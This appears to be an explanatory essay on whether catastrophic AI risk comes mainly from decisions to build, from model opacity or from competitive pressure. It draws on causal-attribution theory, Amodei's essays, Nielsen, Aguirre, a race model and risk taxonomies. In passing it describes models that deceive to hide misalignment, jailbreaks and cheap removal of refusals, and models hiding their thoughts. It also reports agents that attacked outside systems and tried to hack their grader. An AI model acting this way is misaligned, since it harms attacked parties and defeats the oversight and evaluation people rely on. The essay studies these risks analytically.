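# Does catastrophic risk from advanced AI come mainly from human decisions to build it?

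## What it means to say that AI danger comes from decisions or from opacity

Advanced AI is general-purpose artificial intelligence at or beyond the level of today's strongest models, including possible future systems that would outperform people at most tasks. A general-purpose system can converse, write software, produce images and operate a computer, whereas older programs each did one job. Some researchers and AI company leaders think advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, or humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Such a catastrophe could come from misuse, when people deliberately use a system to cause harm, or from misalignment, when a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

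People who worry about catastrophic risk from advanced AI trace it to different sources. Some blame opacity, meaning that developers can't explain why a trained model behaves as it does or reliably predict what it will do. Others blame the decision to build, meaning that a company or state deliberately chooses to train or deploy a more powerful system with some knowledge of the risk. Still others blame the competitive pressure behind that decision, since each developer expects to lose ground to rivals if it alone slows down. These explanations partly answer different questions, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how a model is made.

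### How developers make a model

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, somebody wrote the lines of code for tipping, and a programmer can find them. A general-purpose AI model has no such lines because it learns from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this process.

The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Researchers call the strengths of the connections between units weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, the network receives an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, and produces an output. An algorithm then measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Over billions or trillions of examples, useful patterns form inside the network. In an image model, the early layers may come to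 respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though nobody wrote a rule for either. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a desirable answer and weakens whatever led to a bad one. The training signal usually depends on the answer, not on how the network reached it, so a model can get the same score on a programming test by solving the problem or by finding a loophole in the test.

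Training produces a very large set of numbers that works. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. The gardener picks the species, the light and the trellis, but cannot predict or fully explain the exact shape that results. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and so has a commercial stake in the subject, but the safety report also says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

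Opacity comes in degrees. Interpretability research tries to reduce it by reading a model's internal workings, and has made some progress. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Opacity is also different from secrecy. Companies withhold a good deal about their models from outsiders, but even their own staff, who can see every number in a model, cannot read its workings.

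Developers still decide a great deal. They choose the model's size and how much computing power to use. They select the data and can filter out dangerous knowledge. They decide which answers to reward, which tests the model must pass, what safeguards to add and whether to give it tools such as a web browser. They may keep the finished system inside the company, sell access to it, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which no one can undo. After release, they decide how closely to monitor it.

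The decision to build is therefore a series of decisions spread over months, and a developer could stop at many points. Opacity also falls partly within those decisions. When a company trains a larger model before it understands the last one, it decides to go ahead without knowing what the new model will do, even though it does not choose that behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, so testing only partly fills this gap in knowledge.

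### Power and opacity in four combinations

Something can be weak or powerful whether or not people understand it. For example, Amodei mentions both snowflakes and economies as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

| | People understand it | It is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | A pocket calculator | A snowflake |
| **Powerful** | A large dam | A national economy |

Advanced AI is like a national economy in that it is both powerful and hard to predict. Governments set taxes and interest rates, but slumps still take them by surprise. A large dam is also powerful, since it holds enough water to destroy the towns below it, but engineers can calculate the load on the wall and add a safety margin, and people live downstream for generations. Much everyday AI is hard to predict but can do little harm. For example, a photo app may label a dog as a cat for reasons that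 no engineer can give, but the mistake hardly matters to the user.

A weak system cannot cause a catastrophe, however poorly people understand it. People often manage powerful systems they understand, but even a perfectly understood one can cause a catastrophe, as when an enemy blows up a dam. This asymmetry between power and opacity comes up again when we try to quantify the two causes.

### What "mainly" can mean

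To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody builds a certain powerful system. If they build it without understanding it, the chance of disaster is 20%. If they do understand it, the chance is 5%. As things stand, the system would be opaque, so the total risk is 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%.

If interpretability research succeeded completely, the risk would fall to 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%, a cut of 75%. If nobody built the system, the risk would fall to zero, a cut of 100%. These cuts, each calculated by removing one cause alone, add up to 175%, so they cannot be the shares of the danger due to opacity and to the decision to build.

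The shares correctly add up to more than 100% because both include the same 13.5 percentage points of risk. Of the 18 points in total, 4.5 depend only on building the AI, while the other 13.5 depend on both building it and its opacity. Making the shares add up to 100% requires an additional rule for dividing those 13.5 points, such as an order for removing the two factors. If opacity is removed first, it accounts for 13.5 points and the decision to build accounts for the remaining 4.5. If the decision to build is removed first, it accounts for all 18.

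Epidemiologists have known about this problem for decades. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a general model in which a disease results from a combination of "component causes". The *Educational note* on types of causes explains that the components are sufficient for the disease when they act together, and that one disease may have many such combinations. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers who do not smoke, 4 for smokers who do not drink, and 12 for people who do both. Among people who do both, giving up smoking would prevent 9 cases in 12, or 75%, and giving up alcohol would prevent 8 in 12, or 67%. Cases that need both habits are counted in both percentages, so the sum of such fractions has no upper limit.

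In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that too little remained for work to account for 40%. Rothman and Greenland call this objection fallacious because it assumes that each case has a single cause. It is the same error to argue that opacity can account for only 10% of AI risk because human choices account for 90%.

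The 100% for the decision to build is also less significant than it seems, because any factor present in every route to an outcome scores 100%. Rothman and Greenland point out that "environment", defined broadly enough, scores 100% for every disease. The electricity supply to data centres likewise scores 100% for AI risk. If the claim is only that there would be no AI disaster if nobody built AI, the same is true of every technology.

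Their example of yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl, is more useful. The birds get yellow legs only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one turn yellow and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that diet causes it. Each is right about what explains the differences on his own farm. Similarly, whether AI danger seems to come from opacity or from decisions can depend on which cases are compared. Among companies that have all decided to build AI, the safer ones may be those that understand their systems better, so opacity will seem to be the cause. If some states build AI and others abstain, but all understand it equally poorly, the decision to build will seem to be the cause.

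Dividing causation into shares makes sense when causes add up, as when two taps fill a bath. It stops making sense when one factor works only through another. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this contrast in "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988). Lawyers face the same problem when dividing damages, and Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, finds multiple meanings in the statement that one thing was "a more important cause" than another. Applied to AI, "mainly" might mean that a factor is present in every route to disaster, which is true of building AI by definition. It might also mean that removing the factor would cut the risk most, or that the factor explains why some developers or countries run more risk than others. Evidence can count for or against the claim on either of these last two readings.

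### Why people still name one cause

The percentages above concern what would happen without some factor. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, distinguishes this "what if?" question from the question "why does it happen?" When people ask why, they usually want one answer. They say the switch turned on the light, although the bulb, wiring and power supply also had to work. Rothman and Greenland say this is because the switch is usually the last thing to act. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the habit was unjustified, since the real cause is the whole set of conditions.

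Judges and lawyers have this habit too, and they prefer to name deliberate human acts as causes. The classic account is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H.L.A. Hart and Antony Honoré. Honoré later restated the idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), writing that the most persuasive explanations point to something abnormal or to an act intended to bring about the outcome. Suppose a man wrongly blocks a path, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips and falls in, the man who blocked the path caused the injury. If a passer-by throws the walker in, people name the passer-by as the cause, and lawyers speak of a "break" in the causal chain. Honoré argued that without some such limit, we would have to credit a student's success in an examination equally to the parent, the teacher and the doctor who made it possible.

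The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions under which a later act breaks the chain of causation in English and American law. Roughly, a responsible person must have acted voluntarily, without coercion, usually with intent or at least recklessly, and for motives that the earlier actor did not supply. On this pattern, different AI disasters would trace back to different people. If a company released a model and a stranger deliberately used it to make a weapon, the stranger's act might count as the cause and the release as background. If a misaligned model did the damage with no such person in between, the chain would run back to the people who built and released the model. They could plead that they did not know what it would do, but they could hardly claim not to have known that it was opaque.

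Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue more broadly in *Cause and Norm* that people pick out as the cause whatever departs from a norm. In an experiment by Knobe and a colleague, participants read about a receptionist whose pens the administrative assistants may take but the professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving none, and the receptionist cannot write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement was 5.2 that the professor caused the problem and 2.8 that the assistant did, although each took one pen. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because the act that broke the rule is generally the one worth preventing next time. The psychologist Mark Alicke has suggested instead that a wish to blame distorts these causal judgments. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward draws on later experiments and finds the habit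 regular and often sensible, though people sometimes single out a factor that would be a poor place to intervene.

Woodward also reports that when an outcome needs two factors together, people tend to pick the rarer or less permissible one as the cause. Most of the risk in the invented example needs both the decision to build and opacity. Someone who regards training ever stronger models as ordinary business will see opacity as abnormal and call it the cause, while someone who thinks that nobody should build what nobody understands will name the decision to build. They could accept every number in the example and still name different causes, because they disagree about what developers ought to do.

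### Cause, responsibility and leverage

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Alicke reports, named three purposes behind such choices. The "lantern" is the factor that makes an event understandable, the "handle" is the factor people can change, and the "stain" is the factor at fault. People arguing about AI often confuse the corresponding questions of what causes the danger, what is easiest to change, and who is responsible.

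Responsibility does not closely track causation, even in law. Honoré notes that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer can be liable for harm an employee caused, and a person who causes harm by lawful conduct may not be liable at all. When several culpable people each contribute something necessary to a harm, courts commonly hold each of them liable for the whole. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) sets out a different view, on which a person can be partly responsible in line with a partial causal contribution. That view is attractive when the contributions simply add up. When they depend on each other, as building AI and its opacity do, someone must first choose a rule for dividing them.

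The answers to these questions differ most under competitive pressure. Hitchcock and Knobe describe an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a backup stands ready to do it if the assassin fails. The victim would have died either way, but the assassin still killed the victim. A developer who says that a rival would have built the same system is in the assassin's position, at least as far as causation goes. If the claim is true, holding back would have changed little, but the developer still built the system.

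In the invented example, suppose that one company's withdrawal would lower the chance that somebody builds the system only from 90% to 88%, because rivals would step in. The total risk would fall from 18% to 17.6%. Suppose that the same company could instead make and share enough progress in interpretability to lower the chance of disaster once somebody builds the system from 20% to 15%. The total risk would then fall by a quarter, to 13.5%. That company would reduce the risk more by working on opacity, even though opacity doesn't play a part in every disaster, as building does. A group of governments that could halve the chance of building, to 45%, would halve the total risk to 9%, so it would do better to work on the decision to build.

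Some legal theorists would assign responsibility to whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Honoré cites Richard Posner's proposal to place it, especially in civil law, on whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply. If that rule were applied to AI, the outcome would depend on facts about cost, namely how soon interpretability could produce useful results and what it would take for competing companies and states to maintain restraint. Restraint here means not developing, or slowing or limiting, a technology that someone has an incentive to pursue.

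## The case for blaming decisions, opacity or competition

How much interpretability could help depends on how much of the danger comes from opacity. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that many of the risks people worry about are "ultimately consequences of this opacity" and would be much easier to deal with if developers could see inside their models. Others think that a perfectly readable model could still cause a catastrophe. One way to test each position is to imagine that the cause it blames is gone and ask what danger would remain.

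### If developers could read their models

Amodei argues that misalignment could arise in training. Nobody writes a model's aims into it, so training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers look for these tendencies by questioning the model and watching what it does. But a deceptive model would give reassuring answers, and Amodei compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity therefore stops developers from ruling the danger out, and it also stops anyone from proving that the danger is real. In 2025 Amodei suspected that this lack of proof was why some people found the arguments compelling and others found them laughable.

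Amodei's argument about misuse mainly concerns models that companies run on their own computers. Companies train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the refusals. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Amodei suggested that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Published weights are a further problem, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

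By 2025, Anthropic's researchers could already trace some of a model's reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the one for "capital" to activate Austin. Anthropic had also run a test in which one team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the fault was planted and the teams knew there was one to find.

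Anthropic then set itself the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also said he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" that could diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, powerful systems might well arrive before there is a reliable way to check them.

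The 2027 deadline is now close, and developers still have no such check. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still lists developers' ability to look inside a model among the factors that decide whether people lose control of it. In a November interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), the researcher Paul Christiano said he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

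Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that several of the most basic debates about the future and safety of AI remain open, and that he expects no answers until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, a rough figure meant to reflect these unsettled disputes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of his essay, he says an AI would need four skills to kill everyone, one of which is the ability to hide its thoughts from people, and that this ability is increasingly common in the newest models. If he is right, models are becoming harder to read in one respect even as the tools for reading them improve.

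In an interview the same year, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving accepted that the AI companies' plans for preventing misalignment might work. But as Tom Reed summarises the problem, all the evidence comes from models that are still subhuman in important respects. Even if we understood today's models perfectly, we would have some doubt about the behaviour of much stronger ones. Irving concludes from this uncertainty that people should decide to pause AI development now.

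Even if interpretability succeeded completely for every model, developers would still have to act on what they saw, and Christiano describes a situation in which they could not. If China could steal an American company's weights and research secrets in the middle of a very rapid advance, the company might see its models going wrong and still be unable to slow down. Competitive pressure would then cause the harm, even though the models were not opaque. Complete interpretability would also leave users with whatever power the models gave them.

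### When the system does what its user wants

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks this power is the fundamental problem. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system to design a pandemic virus and help release it. A well-aligned system would refuse, but not everyone will build systems that refuse. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous truths from them, and many open-source groups will set different limits from today's companies. Refusals are also cheap to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents by retraining it for only a few hundred dollars.

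This scenario depends on the claim that a system that understands the world well enough to be very useful will also understand how to do great harm, just as quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and to nuclear weapons. Nielsen draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some undiscovered technology would inevitably end humanity once found. Nielsen's version is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could do this and is cheap and easy to make. Nobody knows of one so far. If one exists, AI that greatly speeds up science might find it within years instead of centuries, and it would then matter little whether the AI itself had stayed under control.

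Much depends on whether the hypothesis is true. Nielsen describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely, and admits that neither could prove his case. People who doubt the hypothesis often feel that causing immense destruction can't be cheap. Nielsen answers with the example of fire, which one person can start for nothing. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it, even though its defences had taken thousands of years to develop. Matches can be made safe only through the buildings and fire services around them, and Nielsen thinks the same will be true of AI.

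The objection he takes most seriously is that societies will cope with dangerous discoveries as they have before, through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, policing and treaties, and with help from AI. He agrees that this works well when problems grow slowly. But institutions can be taken by surprise, as Admiral William Leahy was after he assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

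Some readers told Nielsen that he was just talking about misuse. He accepts that this is literally true, but argues that work on misalignment also affects misuse. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer. Researchers developed it to align AI, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped set off the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen argues that alignment researchers make models easier to sell by making them more controllable, and so bring the dangerous power closer. The same criticism could be made of interpretability, since Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that Anthropic would try to use it for commercial advantage in industries where customers need explanations.

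The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes has pointed out that this argument fits badly if a single superintelligent system comes to dominate the world, because nearly everything would then depend on that system's aims. Nielsen grants that alignment would matter in that case, though he still calls it a subsidiary goal and thinks the market will supply plenty of it. This is a large concession, because the importance of opacity relative to power then depends on whether one system dominates or many compete, and nobody knows which will happen.

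Amodei has himself described a danger that perfect interpretability would not remove. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies as a tier of risk because they could use their products to "brainwash" enormous numbers of users. A company that did this would want its model as well understood and obedient as possible.

### Choosing what to build

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that if the danger lies in the power of AI systems, the remedy is to avoid creating that power. He calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable" and points out that governments have already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and human bioengineering. He wants to prevent the combination of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. Companies could keep building "Tool AI", which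 might be extremely capable but would never combine all three. Governments would enforce this limit by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a system. Aguirre thinks they could check compliance because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

His case relies partly on opacity. He asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. But he also thinks that solving alignment would leave many of the risks in place, including mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few companies, and war between states that fear falling behind. He would allow more powerful systems only once people had the scientific understanding and institutions to build them safely. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, also ties the danger to timing,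 forecasting an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI "this decade".

Tool AI would not remove all the danger. Nielsen worries about scientific ingenuity in general, and a narrow system for designing proteins or viruses could add to that ingenuity without being autonomous. Aguirre replies that people can govern the risks of tools as they govern those of other powerful technologies. That seems reasonable for most tools, but a cheap recipe for ruin, if one exists, would be the exception.

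The larger disagreement is about whether anyone can make Aguirre's choice. In 2025 Amodei thought no one could, because the forces driving the technology were too powerful to stop. But he also wrote that people could change the order in which they built things, the uses they chose and the way they introduced AI to society. In a footnote he doubted that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address risk, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought a slowdown would become "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger appeared, and he did not think it had.

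By September 2026, Amodei was calling for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). One reason he gives is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His other reason is an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In 2025 he had expected the "smoking gun" to come from interpretability, but he was persuaded instead by behaviour that anyone could recognise as dangerous without examining a model's weights.

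In his essay of November 2026, Amodei writes that the risks from AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it. He presents this as a conclusion he reached early in his career, and his remark about steering the bus fits that account, though it looks like a reversal of "inexorable". In 2025 he doubted that a slowdown was possible, but he now wants laws that would pace the whole industry and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits, because he believes that companies can build it safely, and because authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. He also still supports restrictions on exports of AI chips to China.

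Opacity also matters in his reasoning, because a slowdown would give people time to work on it. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment, like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" and believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If researchers learned nothing in that time, a slowdown would mostly postpone the danger.

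The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable but objects to Anthropic making the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and would gain from rules that the industry wrote for itself. Amodei's proposals partly answer this objection, since they place outside evaluators inside the companies and give governments a role, but a company can more easily recommend slowing down when it is ahead.

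### When each builder has little choice

Karpf writes that the path of any new technology "bends toward money", and that regulations determine which uses make money. This moves the blame from the people who build AI to the incentives around them. This view is usually called "structural", a name that comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, analysts mostly sorted the ways AI might do harm into misuse and accidents, and looked for the person who behaved badly or the system that failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third perspective, focused on how a technology changes the situation that everyone is in. AI might create new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance. It might also make a competition look winner-take-all.

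They mention nuclear deterrence as an area where the older categories fit poorly. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles, each side might fear losing its weapons in a surprise attack and be more willing to strike first in a crisis. War would then be more likely even if the AI worked perfectly, its makers understood every part of it, and nobody misused it in the ordinary sense.

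In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has a reservation about the word "structural" because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The same could be true of AI companies under competitive pressure. Incentives may explain why a company cut its safety tests, but somebody at the company approved the cut, and a legislature may have declined to forbid it.

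### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can produce disaster. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

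Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 minus a number called enmity if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its expected payoff becomes 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54, while its rival's drops to about 0.4. The rival has the same reason to lower its own safety level, and so on.

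Both teams stop cutting safety when they reach 0.5. Each then expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 would expect 0.238, and one that went back up to 0.6 would expect 0.243, so neither gains by moving alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half the payoff it would have had with full safety.

With n teams and enmity e, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Increasing the number of teams from two to five would lower it to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster to 80%, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous. Halving the enmity between the two teams would bring them back to full safety, and so would doubling µ to 2, since skill would then matter more and corner-cutting less.

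The most surprising result concerns information. Putting two teams and an enmity of 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

To see why this knowledge increases the danger, suppose both teams know one has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the follower could overtake it with any safety level below 0.3. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead. The follower would then have to give up all safety to win, which isn't worth the risk. A narrow lead that both teams can see is thus very dangerous, and in this case the chance of disaster is 80%.

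When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger if µ is high enough, because only weak teams take large risks and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. But Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams and less enmity are safer in most cases, and they recommend joint projects and mergers.

This race involves no opacity, since each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, yet disaster still follows half the time in the basic case. Armstrong and colleagues say in a footnote that a refined version could include uncertainty about safety levels. They also assume that a team can have complete safety if it is willing to give up enough speed. If the best known methods could reach a safety level of only 0.7, competition would still lead the two teams in the example to lower their safety to 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. If they merged and took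 every precaution they knew of, a 30% chance would remain, and only better understanding could reduce it.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out the decision to build, because no team can withdraw and somebody always finishes. Aguirre proposes adding the option they omitted, an enforceable agreement that nobody crosses the line. Merging the teams would leave Nielsen's problem unchanged or make it worse, because one organisation would hold all the power.

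It is also doubtful that precautions always slow a team down. One reader in a discussion titled *AI arms race* suggested that teams may have to be safe in some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. Self-driving cars offer some support for this. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, outlasted its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence to operate. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Amodei hopes for something similar among AI companies, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

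These examples show that competition can reward safety, but only safety that customers, regulators or recruits can see. A car crash is visible, and people know whom to blame. But a model could have a hidden tendency that causes no trouble until the model is much more powerful. The company would lose nothing in the meantime, so here opacity would make the race worse.

### Control over deployment

The account of the self-driving companies comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They think its benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, when people put a system to use, and much less from development. In their view, a capable system becomes dangerous if people give it power, so society should control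 that step. They recommend safeguards from ordinary engineering: giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring what it does, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit.

On this view, opacity is a practical difficulty that also slows AI's adoption to some extent. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use as an early warning. Failures like this are one reason hospitals and other cautious users adopt complex AI slowly. Amodei also noted in 2025 that opacity keeps models out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions that lenders must by law be able to explain.

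Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it make important decisions. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They also doubt that anyone can prevent misuse by making a model refuse every harmful request, because harm depends on context. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and secure browsers can do more than the model to prevent fraud.

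They also think that drastic limits on who may build AI would do harm. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost, so enforcement would have to keep getting harsher. If a few companies supplied all the AI, a single flaw could affect everything built on it, and defenders would lose tools they need. Aguirre replies that the chip supply is concentrated enough to police. That is plausible for the largest systems today, but it becomes less so as the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls.

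Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Irving about how much time there is to learn about the risk. They reject estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as guesses with no good basis, and want governments to reduce the uncertainty through research and monitoring while making society more resilient. Irving doesn't claim precision either, but he expects the answers to come too late to be useful. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, their approach leaves time to learn from smaller failures. They also say governments should be ready to change course if AI spreads faster.

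Two parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument now look weaker than they did in 2025. They set military AI aside as needing separate analysis, although Aguirre blames the race partly on fear of a rival's military advantage. They also argued that the pace of progress in AI methods has little direct effect on AI's risks, because the harm comes from deployment. Yet in the incident that alarmed Amodei, before any customer was involved, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. Better security at the targets would have helped, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But a company that tests a powerful system has already given it some access to the world, and the faster the systems improve, the more harm one of them could do before anyone decides to deploy it.

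## Estimates that divide AI risk between people and systems

The arguments so far show how decisions, opacity and competition could each lead to catastrophe, but not how much each contributes. Researchers have tried to estimate this in several ways. The simplest is to sort possible disasters by who would cause them.

### Sorting disasters by who acted

The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use a decision tree to sort the harms that AI could do to a whole society. They first ask whether a single group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If there is such a group, they ask what it expected to happen and whether it meant any harm. The answers lead to six categories:

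| Category | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash the stock market |
| Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major impact | AI-written hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Worse than expected | The creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
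| Wilful indifference | The creators expected harm but did not intend it | A company keeps running a profitable system that harms its users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Creators outside government intended harm | Terrorists build an AI weapon |
| State weaponisation | A state intended harm | A government uses AI in a civil war |

The stock market example is a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes before people managed to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell also imagine a case that people could not reverse. Companies adopt AI assistants for their managers and later replace the managers with them. Fully automated companies make deals faster, so they prefer to trade with each other, and companies that keep human staff fail. Eventually mines, factories and freight firms form a "production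 web" that can run without people. Nobody can follow what these companies are doing. The web uses up farmland and drinking water, a result no company chose when it automated, and by the time people realise this, they depend on the web for their basic needs.

The six categories roughly match the rival explanations of AI danger. Harms that turn out bigger or worse than expected come from ignorance. Weaponisation and indifference come from decisions, and diffusion of responsibility is the structural danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. But Critch and Russell classify harms by the creators' state of mind. A catastrophe caused by a misaligned model would count as worse than expected if its makers had thought the model safe, and as wilful indifference if they had foreseen a substantial risk, however opaque the model was. In 2023 leading AI executives signed a statement that ranked the risk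 of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so their companies would probably fall under indifference, though that label is harsh for a company that works hard to prevent a danger it foresees.

In Critch and Russell's own story about indifference, the harm requires both the managers' indifference and the system's opacity. Some employees of a technology company suspect that its automated testing system is learning to harm users, and one of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors find no proof because the system is too hard to analyse. No law requires the company to make it intelligible, and the company carries on.

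*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It classifies them by whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes in the first one that fits, and AI is last on the list, so a killing that both a state and an AI system intended would count as the state's.

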